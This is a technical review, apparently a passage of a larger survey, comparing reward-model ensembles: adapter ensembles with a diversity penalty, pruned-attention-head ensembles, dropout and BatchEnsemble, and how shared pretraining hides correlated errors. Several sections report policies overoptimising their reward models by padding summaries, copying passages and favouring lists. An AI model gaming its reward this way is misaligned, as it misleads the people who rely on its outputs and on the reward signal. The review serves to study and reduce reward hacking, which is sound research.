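The order of the data could also explain some of the adapters' lead. The adapter ensemble trained on the noisy labels first and the human labels last. Zhang and colleagues trained the other designs on both datasets too, but they describe two separate phases only for the adapters. Training the output heads in the same two phases, without adapters, would have separated the effect of the data order from the effect of the adapters.

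The results also provide little evidence about whether disagreement among members is useful. The main experiments used the members' mean score, and replacing it with a lower confidence bound, which penalizes disagreement, made no significant difference. Averaging alone may explain why the ensembles did better than a single model.

### A penalty for similar adapters

Zhai and colleagues found that ordinary adapter ensembles gave poor uncertainty estimates. They suspected that the members were too similar, since each one learns only an update to the same weights. Their remedy is an extra term in the training objective:

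1. For each adapted weight matrix, stack the A matrices of all N members on top of one another. The result has Nr rows and d columns.
2. Consider the rank of this stack, the number of linearly independent rows. It is r if all the members have the same A (with independent rows), and Nr if no row is a combination of the others.
3. Replace the rank with the nuclear norm, because the rank changes in whole steps and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors along perpendicular directions. The rank only counts how many of these values are not zero.
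4. Divide by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Otherwise, training could raise the term just by making the weights larger.
5. Average this ratio over the adapted matrices and reward a high value, with a coefficient λ that sets the strength.

Zhai and colleagues call the resulting formula a loss, but training should maximise both of its terms. A developer who instead minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss needs to subtract the diversity term from it.

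If two members have rank-1 adapters on two input features and both have A = (1, 0), stacking their A matrices gives a matrix with singular values √2 and 0. Its nuclear and Frobenius norms are both √2, so the ratio of nuclear to Frobenius norm is 1. If one member has A = (1, 0) and the other has A = (0, 1), both singular values are 1. The nuclear norm is then 2 and the Frobenius norm is still √2, so the ratio rises to about 1.41.

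In a large network, though, random A matrices are nearly orthogonal at initialization. For five rank-16 adapters in a network of width 4,096, the highest possible ratio is √80, or 8.94, and independent random entries already give about 8.92. The penalty can therefore do little to make the matrices more different at first, though it can stop them from becoming more alike later. It also favours equal singular values within each member's A, so any benefit might come from making each adapter use its full rank. Knowing how the ratio changed in training would help to settle this, but Zhai and colleagues do not report it.

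A high ratio does not guarantee different errors either. Suppose the network encodes an answer's length in two separate input directions. One adapter could read length from the first and another from the second, and both could learn to reward longer answers. Their A matrices would be orthogonal, but both scores would rise on a long, bad answer. Two members with the same A can also behave differently if their B matrices differ, because the term does not include B.

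Their training objective is also unusual because it applies the Bradley–Terry model to the members' mean score, whereas *RewardUQ* averages the members' separate losses. Suppose one member scores the preferred answer 5 points above the rejected one, and another scores it 1 point below. The mean gap is 2, which gives a loss of 0.13. The average of their separate losses is 0.66, mostly from the member that ranked the pair wrongly. Training on the mean corrects that member's error less strongly, so members can disagree even about familiar answers. High disagreement is therefore a less specific sign of an unfamiliar answer.

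### What the penalty changed

Zhai and colleagues trained Llama2-7B reward models on human judgments of helpfulness. They also trained smaller OPT reward models (about 350 million parameters) on summaries of Reddit posts, using labels from a gold reward model. Each ensemble had five members.

| Reward model | Llama2-7B accuracy | Llama2-7B calibration error | OPT accuracy | OPT calibration error |
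|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fully tuned model | 0.685 | 0.515 | 0.694 | 0.485 |
| Five adapters | 0.710 | 0.496 | 0.697 | 0.480 |
| Five adapters with the penalty | 0.720 | 0.485 | 0.697 | 0.481 |

The penalty added one percentage point of accuracy for Llama2-7B and none for OPT. The table does not include an ensemble of full copies, so it does not show how much diversity or accuracy is lost by sharing one network. It also does not include a single adapter, so the increase from 0.685 to 0.710 could come from averaging five members or from adapters overfitting less than full fine-tuning does.

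The calibration errors are very large, partly because of how Zhai and colleagues compute them. Expected calibration error groups predictions by their stated probability and compares that probability with the fraction that were correct. Zhai and colleagues instead group pairs by the preferred answer's reward minus the rejected answer's, so nearly every group contains only correctly ranked pairs or only wrongly ranked ones.

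A model that gives one answer in each of 1,000 pairs a 70% chance of being preferred, and is right 700 times, is perfectly calibrated. Under this grouping, the 700 correct pairs have an accuracy of 1 and a stated probability of 0.7, while the 300 wrong pairs have an accuracy of 0 and a stated probability of 0.3. Both groups therefore have an error of 0.3. With conventional grouping, *RewardUQ* found errors that were typically below 0.1. The drop from 0.515 to 0.485 is thus weak evidence of better calibration.

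The results on disagreement are more informative. Zhai and colleagues trained one policy against the ordinary adapter ensemble and another against the ensemble with the diversity penalty, and tracked disagreement as each policy moved away from its starting point. With the ordinary adapters, disagreement rose quickly between a KL divergence of 0 and 50, which made it hard to tell good answers from those the policy gave once it was overoptimised, at a divergence of roughly 50 to 100. With the diversity penalty, disagreement rose more gradually. Because the two policies produced different answers, part of this contrast may come from the answers rather than the ensembles. Scoring one fixed set of answers with both ensembles would have been a cleaner test.

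A diverse ensemble was not enough to protect the policy. When Zhai and colleagues optimised the members' mean score on the summarisation task, the policy still overoptimised clearly. They then used the reward

m − β₂(u − ū),

where m is the members' mean score, u is their standard deviation, ū is the average of u over all earlier samples, and β₂ sets the strength. Over four seeds, this kept disagreement within a limited range and eliminated the overoptimisation. The proxy reward ended lower and the gold reward higher.

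This experiment is better evidence for penalising disagreement than for the nuclear norm, because it does not include ordinary adapters with the same uncertainty penalty. The full method also beat standard RLHF on both tasks, but that baseline used a single, fully tuned reward model. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty penalty may keep the policy from giving good answers and computing singular values adds training time.

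### Adapter ensembles in 2025 and 2026

*RewardUQ* is a recent example of an adapter ensemble for reward modelling. Researchers have also trained ensembles of policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. A DPO policy implies a reward, β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], up to a term that depends only on the prompt, so several DPO adapters on one language model also form an ensemble of reward functions.

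*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) splits the preference data into disjoint subsets and trains one adapter on each. Two bootstrap samples would have about 40% of the original pairs in common, whereas these subsets have none. However, each of the L members learns from only 1/L of the labels. To combine the members, the method takes each one's implied reward, subtracts that member's average over answers to the same prompt from outside its own subset, and uses the lowest result. The subtraction removes prompt-dependent offsets that would otherwise distort the minimum. The method improved on ordinary DPO for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

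Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026), in *Soft Specialists*, keep all the data for every member but change the loss. If pᵢ is the probability that member i gives to the recorded preference, the loss for one pair and M members is

−(1/α) log[(p₁^α + … + p_M^α) / M].

As α approaches 0, this loss becomes the ordinary average of the members' losses. With a larger α, each pair has more influence on the members that already assign it a high probability. Suppose two members give a pair probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The ordinary average weights them equally, while α = 0.8 gives them weights of about 0.71 and 0.29, which reduces the pressure on the second member to match the first.

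Cordero-Encinar and colleagues tested ten DPO adapters on prompts that a model might refuse. Raising α from 0 to 0.8 about doubled the variance of the members' refusal rates on a set of borderline prompts (from 0.054 to 0.118 for Phi-3-mini and from 0.060 to 0.141 for Nemotron-3-8B), but hardly changed it on openly harmful prompts. They interpret the variance as epistemic uncertainty, but part of it arises because their method lets members specialise in conflicting labels. More labels with the same conflict would not remove that part. A reward that penalised the variance would steer the policy away from answers on which people disagree, as well as from unfamiliar ones.

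Simpler settings may also matter. In *POETS*, raising the rank of last-layer adapters from 16 to 256 made the policies more diverse, and bootstrapping was a key source of diversity. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), which trained a large population of adapted models to predict brain activity, found the opposite: changing the seed, the rank, the adapted layers or the training subset made little difference. If each member's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error for n members is

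σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

With ρ = 0.8, going from 8 members to 100 lowers this only from 0.825σ² to 0.802σ². Adding similar adapters soon stops helping.

Two studies from other fields suggest that the low-rank form itself limits diversity. *ST-LoRA* (2026), on segmenting agricultural images, found adapter members less diverse than fully trained ones under the same training schedule, although random changes to the training images narrowed the gap. *LoMETab* (2026), on models for tabular data, compared adding a low-rank matrix to the shared weights with multiplying each weight by a factor built from a low-rank matrix. The additive members quickly settled at a low level of diversity, while the multiplicative ones stayed more diverse. Its models were trained from scratch, so the result may not carry over to a pretrained reward model. In the brain-encoding study, useful diversity came mainly from changes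 in model architecture, which adapters on one shared network cannot provide.

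## Building members from different attention heads

Another way to make the members differ is to remove different attention heads from each one, which changes the shared network's architecture slightly, whereas adapters leave it unchanged. Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, built such ensembles for classifying images and text and named them Hydra Ensembles. No published work appears to test the method on reward models. The closest work on language models, *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025), removes a different attention head from each copy of one model, but the copies write answers to mathematics problems rather than score them.

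### What an attention head contributes

From the layer's input X, which has one row per position in the text, an attention head computes queries Q = XW_Q, keys K = XW_K and values V = XW_V. Its output is

Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V,

where d_k is the length of each query. The softmax produces weights that sum to 1, so each position receives a weighted average of the values at other positions. A layer with H attention heads then adds up their contributions,

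Z₁O₁ + Z₂O₂ + … + Z_H O_H,

where O_h is the block of the output matrix that belongs to attention head h. Setting O_h to zero deletes one term and leaves the others alone, although later layers then receive a different input.

Some attention heads perform identifiable functions. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes a 2019 analysis of BERT, an early language model, in which single attention heads picked out the direct objects of verbs or the determiners of nouns with over 75% accuracy. In a reward model, one attention head might carry information about whether the answer addresses the question, and another about whether the answer is a neat list. An ensemble member without the second head would have to use other information, and might give a different score from the other members to a neat list that doesn't address the question.

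Members built from different attention heads will score answers differently only if those heads carry different information, and transformers contain a lot of duplication. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) found that many heads could be removed at test time with little loss in performance, and that some layers worked with only one. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), removing the attention from up to eight whole layers of a language model usually lowered accuracy by less than 0.06. This redundancy lets pruned members stay accurate but makes them less diverse, because a member that has lost only unnecessary heads will score answers much as the original did. Reward models probably inherit their unnecessary heads from the language model, since *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, 2026) found that fine-tuning changes attention behaviour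 little or not at all.

### From one transformer to three members

Gabetni and colleagues build a Hydra Ensemble in five steps:

1. Copy one trained transformer three times. Their main image model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.
2. Remove a different set of attention heads from each copy. On ImageNet, a standard image classification dataset, an average of eight per layer remain.
3. Fine-tune each copy separately on the same data, or skip this step. They skipped it for most experiments with CLIP, a model that matches images to captions.
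4. Average the weights of the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, so that all the members use the same ones.
5. Place the surviving attention heads side by side in grouped layers, where each member's weights act only on that member's input. All three members then run in one pass.

The averaging relies on the copies having started from the same weights. Because they did, each unit still has roughly the same function in every copy, which is not true of networks trained from scratch.

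One pass through the combined network takes more computation than one pass through the original. In a layer of width d, the attention matrices have 4d² parameters and the feed-forward matrices 8d². Three members that each keep two thirds of the attention heads have 8d² attention parameters between them and share 8d² feed-forward parameters, for a total of 16d², compared with 12d² for one model and 36d² for three separate models. But the shared feed-forward layers still have to process each member's representation separately, so the multiplications per position come to 8d² + 24d² = 32d², or 2.7 times those of a single model. Gabetni and colleagues report 2.6 times for the whole network.

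They nevertheless report that, with 16-bit numbers and batches of four images, the ensemble takes only 1.07 times as long to run as a single model. It took 24.6 seconds on the test set, compared with 23.1 for a single model and 69.1 for three separate models. With 32-bit numbers, the ensemble took 82.4 seconds and the single model 31.3, a ratio of 2.6. The 16-bit ratio looks too low, because the pruned models probably ran on faster attention code. One pruned model took 13.2 seconds, although it needs only 12% fewer multiplications than the unpruned one. The ensemble took 1.9 times as long as that pruned model. A reward model with billions of parameters that scores large batches would leave less of the processor idle, so its ratio would probably be closer to 2.6.

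For the 7-billion-parameter reward model in the earlier comparison, three members with separately fine-tuned attention heads would add about 2.1 billion parameters, compared with 25 million for adapters. Without fine-tuning, the members would add none, because each is only a list of which attention heads to use.

### Choosing what to remove

Gabetni and colleagues offer two ways of choosing which attention heads to remove. One, Taylor pruning, estimates how much the loss would change if a weight became zero, which to first order is the weight times its gradient. They average the absolute value of this product over each head's query, key and value weights, and remove the heads with the lowest averages. They prune one layer at a time and recompute the gradients after each. This method takes little computation and needs only a small sample of ordinary data.

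The alternative, circuit extraction, measures the effect of each removal directly:

1. Switch off one attention head by zeroing its output block, measure the network's performance on validation data, and switch it back on.
2. Do the same for every other attention head that remains.
3. Permanently remove the one whose absence left the best performance.
4. Repeat until enough have gone.

Performance can mean accuracy, the ability to tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, or the average of the two. Each choice leaves a different set of heads, called a circuit. Removing 48 of 144 attention heads this way takes 5,784 evaluations. A reward model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads would need about 291,000 evaluations to remove a third of its heads, so a developer would have to find a more efficient search.

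The case against Taylor pruning is that a score computed on ordinary data cannot register an attention head that matters only for unusual inputs. Gabetni and colleagues give a theoretical version. Let δ be the change that pruning makes to the weights, g the gradient of the loss on noisy data, and H_noisy and H_clean the matrices of second derivatives on noisy and clean data. If the network starts at a minimum of the clean loss, pruning widens the gap between noisy and clean loss by about

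g·δ + ½ δᵀ(H_noisy − H_clean)δ.

They assume that the first term is not negative and that the matrix difference is positive definite. The result follows almost immediately from these assumptions. The first term was positive in two image models. For the second assumption, they checked only that the diagonal entries were larger on noisy data, which is a weaker condition than positive definiteness.

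The experiments without fine-tuning are more persuasive. On ImageNet, Taylor pruning cut accuracy from 80.7% to 66.5%, while circuit extraction cut it to 73.6%. Taylor pruning also lowered the AUROC more. The AUROC here is the percent chance that a random unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. On unfamiliar datasets that resemble ImageNet, it fell from 78.0 to 68.1 with Taylor pruning and to 73.8 with circuit extraction. However, Taylor pruning slightly improved the AUROC for a model trained on CIFAR-100, a smaller image dataset, when the unfamiliar images were very different from the familiar ones.

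Fine-tuning repaired most of the damage. The fine-tuned Taylor ensemble was more accurate than the circuit ensemble on artificially corrupted ImageNet images (56.5% vs. 54.6%), so the theory is a poor guide to members that have been trained further.

### What the ensemble added

The main results are for ImageNet and for SST-2, a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative. All the pruned models in this table were fine-tuned after pruning.

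| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet AUROC | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 80.7 | 84.4 | 92.6 | 70.2 |
| Three separate models | 82.2 | 85.5 | 93.0 | 74.8 |
| One pruned model (circuit) | 80.2 | 85.7 | 92.8 | 75.0 |
| Hydra Ensemble (Taylor) | 81.2 | 85.4 | 93.0 | 71.9 |
| Hydra Ensemble (circuit) | 80.9 | 86.3 | 92.6 | 77.6 |

The three separate ImageNet models were pretrained and fine-tuned independently. The SST-2 baseline is weaker because its three classifiers start from the same pretrained BERT and differ only in the random seeds used after pretraining. The SST-2 accuracies are practically equal, since they differ by 0.45 percentage points, or four of the 872 test reviews.

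The circuit ensemble has the highest AUROC on both datasets, but pruning one model, without an ensemble, already achieves about two thirds of its improvement over a single model. The baselines also lacked the examples of unfamiliar inputs that circuit extraction used to choose attention heads. Gabetni and colleagues kept the datasets containing those examples out of the test, but the choice could still favour attention heads that help with unfamiliar inputs in general. The Taylor ensemble, which had no such examples, had a slightly lower AUROC than the separate models on ImageNet and a clearly lower one on SST-2.

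In an appendix, Gabetni and colleagues measured diversity more directly. For each member, they randomly chose 48 attention heads to remove from a pool of 100, using a single circuit ranking. Any two of these sets share about 23 heads. They measured the mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. It is zero when all the members predict the same probabilities.

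| What differs between members | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (separate models) | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Attention heads removed | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Order of the training data | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Removing different attention heads produced diversity, while fine-tuning the same pruned network on reordered data produced almost none. The members were nearly as diverse as separate models on familiar images, but had only about half as much mutual information as separate models on unfamiliar images, where disagreement matters most.

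Averaging the feed-forward layers hardly changed the other results. Accuracy went from 81.0% to 80.9%, and AUROC stayed at 86.3. Gabetni and colleagues conclude that the averaging preserves diversity, but these numbers don't establish that. The AUROC measures confidence by the highest class probability in the averaged prediction, not by how much the members disagree. Since one pruned model already scores 85.7, the AUROC could have stayed high even if the members had become more alike. Comparing the mutual information before and after averaging would have been a better test.

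### Dropout masks, BatchEnsemble and MIMO

Dropout is another way to draw several members from one network. It sets random activations to zero during training. If a developer leaves it on at test time, each random mask gives a slightly different prediction and can count as a member. This adds no parameters, but every mask needs its own pass through the layers it affects. *RewardUQ* includes dropout in its comparison of reward models. Two answers to the same prompt should get the same masks, because otherwise part of the difference between their rewards comes from the masks.

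BatchEnsemble gives member i two vectors, r_i and s_i, for each weight matrix W. The member multiplies the input by s_i coordinate by coordinate, applies W, and multiplies the output by r_i in the same way. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this adds 8,192 numbers per member, a sixteenth as many as a rank-16 adapter. *BatchEnsemble* (2020), the original paper, found that the members' disagreement was useful in bandit problems, where a program chooses between options with uncertain payoffs, and that the method outperformed dropout on these problems.

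Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*. They trained small image classifiers and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the members' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical. On unfamiliar images, the divergence was 0.277 for separate networks, 0.122 for dropout and 0.010 for BatchEnsemble. In a still smaller network, the BatchEnsemble members' weights had a cosine similarity of almost 1. They note that the original BatchEnsemble experiments used larger networks and longer training, so their own result may not hold at every scale. But a developer who wants to use BatchEnsemble for rewards should first check that the members differ.

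MIMO (multi-input, multi-output) trains one network to make separate predictions for several unrelated inputs at once. At test time all the inputs are the same, so the predictions act as an ensemble. Because the network has to learn to handle several inputs during training, MIMO is a poor fit for a reward model built from an existing language model.

Gabetni and colleagues tested all of these on ImageNet with the same image architecture. The AUROC was 83.7 for dropout, 84.3 for BatchEnsemble, 83.6 for MIMO and 84.2 for an ensemble of three rank-4 adapters. None of them beat the single model's 84.4. On CIFAR-100, however, MIMO scored 88.1 and three separate models scored 86.1, so the ranking depends on the dataset.

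### What would change for a reward model

A classifier gives a probability for each class, so even a single network provides some measure of its confidence. A reward model gives only one number, and a low reward means a bad answer, not an uncertain judgment. Its uncertainty has to come from the spread of the members' scores, so the mutual information figures are a better guide than the AUROC figures to how Hydra Ensembles might work on rewards.

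The pairwise loss makes it harder to choose which attention heads to remove. The natural replacement for classification accuracy is the fraction of pairs that a member ranks correctly, but this ignores shifts in the scores. Removing an attention head that adds about 2 points to every answer changes no ranking, but it leaves the member's scores offset from the others, which distorts the minimum across members just as an offset between output heads does. Pruning can also shrink the gaps between a member's rewards, which gives that member less influence on the mean. Centring the scores would remove the offset, but the gaps would also need rescaling.

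In a reward model with a linear output head, the reward is an exact sum of contributions from the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer, but the size of a part's contribution may not show how much the reward depends on it. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this in two reward models with 8 billion parameters by replacing each part's activations on the preferred answer with those from the rejected one and recording how much the reward changed. The rank correlation between the size of this change and the size of the part's contribution averaged −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. The last feed-forward layers contributed most to the reward, but in several cases replacing early layers changed it far more. The test used only three pairs per model and looked at whole layers rather than individual heads, so the exact correlations mean little. The results are still a good reason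 to switch attention heads off and measure the effect, rather than just remove the heads that contribute least.

*High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) found that removing attention heads from the highest eight layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did less harm than removing them from the lowest eight. Pruning only the highest layers would also save computation, as placing adapters only there does, but the ensemble members would share any errors from the lower layers.

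A policy in training is a harder test than a fixed set of unfamiliar images, because it moves towards answers the ensemble overrates. If a mistake comes from the shared feed-forward layers, or from attention heads that every member kept, the members may all make it without disagreeing. Circuit extraction could use answers from an overoptimised policy as its unfamiliar examples, with labels to confirm that they are bad. But a new policy trained against the resulting ensemble might exploit different mistakes, so a fair test would have to train that policy and compare its gold reward with that of a policy trained against an ensemble of full copies.

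## Measuring how much diversity sharing removes

When every member makes the same mistake, their scores are similar, so a developer cannot tell from the scores alone how much diversity a shared network has removed. The members' shared error can be much larger than the disagreement between their scores.

### How shared errors hide

Put the members' scores on a common scale, remove any offsets, and call the difference between a member's score and the answer's true quality its error. Suppose each member's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ. The error of the mean of k members then has variance

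σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k],

the same formula that limits the value of adding more adapters. The variance of the scores around their own mean, which is what a developer can observe, has the expected value

σ²(1 − ρ).

For positive ρ, each error behaves like the sum of a common part with variance ρσ² and an individual part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging shrinks the individual parts and leaves the common part unchanged. Disagreement depends only on the individual parts, because the common part shifts every score equally.

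With three members and σ = 1, the formulas give:

| | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the mean's error | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Typical standard deviation across members | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Visible spread divided by true error | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| Equivalent number of independent members | 1.07 | 1.88 |

At ρ = 0.9, the spread among members is about a third of the error of their mean. A lower confidence bound with c = 1 would subtract 0.32 from a score that is typically wrong by 0.97. Adding members would not help, because the variance of the mean's error cannot fall below 0.9. With 100 members, the ratio is still a third.

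The last row is k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), a formula from survey sampling that Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, apply to panels of reward models. (Their measure of disagreement divides by k instead of k − 1, so its expected value has an extra factor of (k − 1)/k.)

A developer could estimate ρ once and multiply the spread by three only if ρ were the same for every answer. The shared error may be large on the same answers where the individual errors are small, and Afrin and Shihab prove that this cannot be detected from the scores alone. Adding any function of the prompt and answer to the true quality, and subtracting it from every member's error, leaves all the scores unchanged. If three members each give a long answer a score of 4, its quality might be 4, or it might be 1 with a shared error of 3. Telling these apart takes outside evidence, such as new human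 labels, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

### What the members have in common

The designs can be ordered by how much their members share:

| Members | Reward-trained features | Pretrained weights | Pretraining data | Preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output heads on one network | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Adapters or attention heads on one network | Partly shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
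| Full copies of one pretrained model | Separate | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Full copies with different pretraining seeds | Separate | Separate | Shared | Shared |
| Different base models | Separate | Separate | Partly shared | Shared |

Output heads all lack the information that their shared representation leaves out, so they share the resulting errors. Zhang and colleagues cited this risk to diversity as their reason for adding adapters.

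Sharing pretrained weights hides a different kind of error. Reward training tends to pick up whichever existing features explain the labels most easily. If the pretrained model represents politeness clearly and factual accuracy poorly, every member may learn to reward politeness, even if training updates all of its weights. Using different random seeds does little to prevent this. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, adapters trained from different seeds changed the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine of 0.026, but the changes they made to the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.934. The part specific to each seed had no correlation with the brain activity the model was meant to predict.

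Members with different pretraining seeds can still share a misconception that appears often in the pretraining data. If the people who labelled the comparisons preferred long answers regardless of content, every member will learn that preference, whatever base model it uses. Resampling the labels does not remove the preference, since each sample has the same bias.

The most direct evidence on the effects of different amounts of sharing comes from game-playing agents. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) varied how many layers the members of an ensemble shared. With more shared layers, the members became less diverse and majority voting helped less, with one game as a possible exception. However, the individual members played better.

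### Full copies of one pretrained model

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) was an early test of whether disagreement is informative when all members start from the same language model. It used small versions of Gopher, a DeepMind language model, with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each member was a complete copy with a new random output layer, and training changed every layer. For each member, a separate coin flip gave each comparison a weight of 2 or 0, so on average half of the comparisons used to train one member were also used to train another.

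The task was to judge summaries of Reddit posts, with about 93,000 human comparisons for training. The ensemble's combined probabilities were well calibrated.

Gleave and Irving then let the ensemble choose its own training data, a procedure called active learning. At each step a 417-million-parameter ensemble saw 16 random comparisons and requested the human label for one, until it had 4,096 labels. They tried three rules for choosing:

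- the comparison with the most evenly balanced prediction;
- the comparison with the highest reward according to one randomly chosen member;
- the comparison with the greatest variance between the members' predicted probabilities.

Over five seeds, none of these did significantly better than choosing at random.

That could mean that disagreement predicted error poorly, or that all the comparisons were about equally useful. To find out, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They trained new ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities, and measured each ensemble's error on a comparison as the KL divergence between its prediction and the true probability. The rank correlation between this error and the members' disagreement was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Resampling the data raised the correlation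 slightly, but not significantly.

An ensemble can be well calibrated even if disagreement among its members is uninformative. Suppose an ensemble gives a 70% probability in 1,000 comparisons, and the true probability is 90% in half of them and 50% in the other half. It is right about 700 times, so it is perfectly calibrated. But if every member gives 70% each time, their scores don't distinguish the two halves.

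The correlation is weak with three members partly because so few members give a noisy estimate of the variance. With 42 members, the relative error of that estimate falls to 22%, but the correlation was still only 0.36. Even a perfect estimate of uncertainty would not reach a correlation of 1, because an uncertain prediction can be right by luck. The study does not estimate the highest achievable correlation, so it is hard to say how far short of it 0.36 falls.

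Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They could not test this because they had no ensemble with separate pretraining for comparison. They also note that they studied only summarisation, where random choice may be unusually hard to beat.

The ensemble members in this study were separate reward models, and *RewardUQ* correctly lists them as such. Ahmed and colleagues, who trained three output heads on one network, later mistakenly described the study as using a shared backbone with different linear heads, and took it to suggest that separate reward models might be necessary. But the weak correlation was found in full copies of the same pretrained model, so replacing output heads with such copies is not a remedy for it.

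### Changing the pretraining seed

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether reward models that share pretraining are less diverse. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and their sample of the pretraining corpus. The researchers then fine-tuned each model with five more seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

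The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and summarising news articles without adding unsupported claims. The first two used human comparisons. The third used a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, so its scores had no arbitrary offset. On held-out data from the training distribution, the 25 models in each grid were almost equally accurate. For the largest models on Reddit summaries, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

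The reward models' scores diverged when one of them chose the answers. A 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, and the others scored its choice. An average summary scored 0.67. The chosen summary scored 2.88 under the model that picked it, 2.63 under models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 under models with different pretraining. Models with the same pretraining therefore gave the choice 89% of the gain over an average summary that the first model had given it, and models with different pretraining gave it 76%.

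These figures give a rough estimate of how much disagreement is lost when members share a pretrained model. The choosing model overrated its choice by 0.53 when measured against models with different pretraining, but by only 0.25 (47% as much) against models with the same pretraining. The percentages were 27% and 29% for the two smaller sizes, and they ranged from 36% to 59% for dialogue, where the models chose from 32 replies.

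If quality and errors are normally distributed and all members are equally accurate, this percentage equals (1 − ρ) for the same pretraining divided by (1 − ρ) for different pretraining. If models with different pretraining made independent errors, the error correlation ρ between models with the same pretraining would be between 0.41 and 0.73 across the two tasks and three sizes. It would be higher if models with different pretraining also shared errors, as they probably did. Under the same assumptions, the confirmed share of the gain should not depend on the number of answers. For the largest models it barely changed, as models with the same pretraining confirmed 90% of the gain with two summaries to choose from and 89% with 64.

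The five-member ensembles showed the same pattern. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a larger reward model preferred the ensemble's choice to an answer from the original policy, using the mean of the members' scores:

| Task and reward model size | One reward model | Five, same pretraining | Five, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
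| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

On summaries, ensembles with the same pretraining achieved about 40% of the improvement of ensembles with different pretraining, and on dialogue between 50% and 70%. The larger reward model had been trained on the same preference data as the ensembles and could share their errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used a language model that had not seen those data as a judge. Its judgments confirmed the advantage of different pretraining on summaries, but the difference on dialogue was not significant.

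In reinforcement learning, the gap between ensembles with the same pretraining and ensembles with different pretraining depended heavily on model size. With 220-million-parameter reward models for dialogue and a weak KL penalty, the larger model's reward for the final policy was −0.35 after training against a single reward model, 0.04 with a same-pretraining ensemble and 1.22 with a different-pretraining ensemble. With 3-billion-parameter reward models and the same penalty, the figures were 2.32, 2.48 and 2.55. For news summaries, ensembles helped little and the kind of ensemble hardly mattered.

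Even different pretraining did not prevent every form of exploitation, because the ensemble members had all learned to reward some of the same features. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected dialogue replies in the preference data were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble with different pretraining, about half of the policy's replies were lists. Its Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post, while its news summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

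The preference data partly explain the long Reddit summaries, since people slightly preferred longer ones, but they explain the lists less easily, because lists were no more common among preferred replies than among rejected ones. The cause may be the pretraining corpus or the architecture, which the members also shared, but the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

### From full copies to shared networks

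The results from Eisenstein and colleagues bear on ensembles built from output heads, adapters or different attention heads, although the study did not test these designs. Members that share a network have the same pretrained weights, and usually more in common than that. With ordinary training, they should therefore disagree no more than full copies of one pretrained model do. Ensembles of such copies already miss about half or more of the overrating that ensembles with different pretraining expose.

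This is an inference, and it has exceptions. Training each member on different data, anchoring it to its own starting point, or adding the penalty that Zhai and colleagues use against similar adapters could make members differ more than a new fine-tuning seed does, but may not make their errors less correlated. No published study appears to have compared output heads, adapters and full copies on the same grid of pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, so there is no measured ρ to compare across the designs.

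### Reward models on different base models

More recent work also finds that the base model has a lasting effect on a reward model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using rank-32 adapters and the same comparisons and settings. Each reward model then scored every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma ones ranked words about relationships higher.

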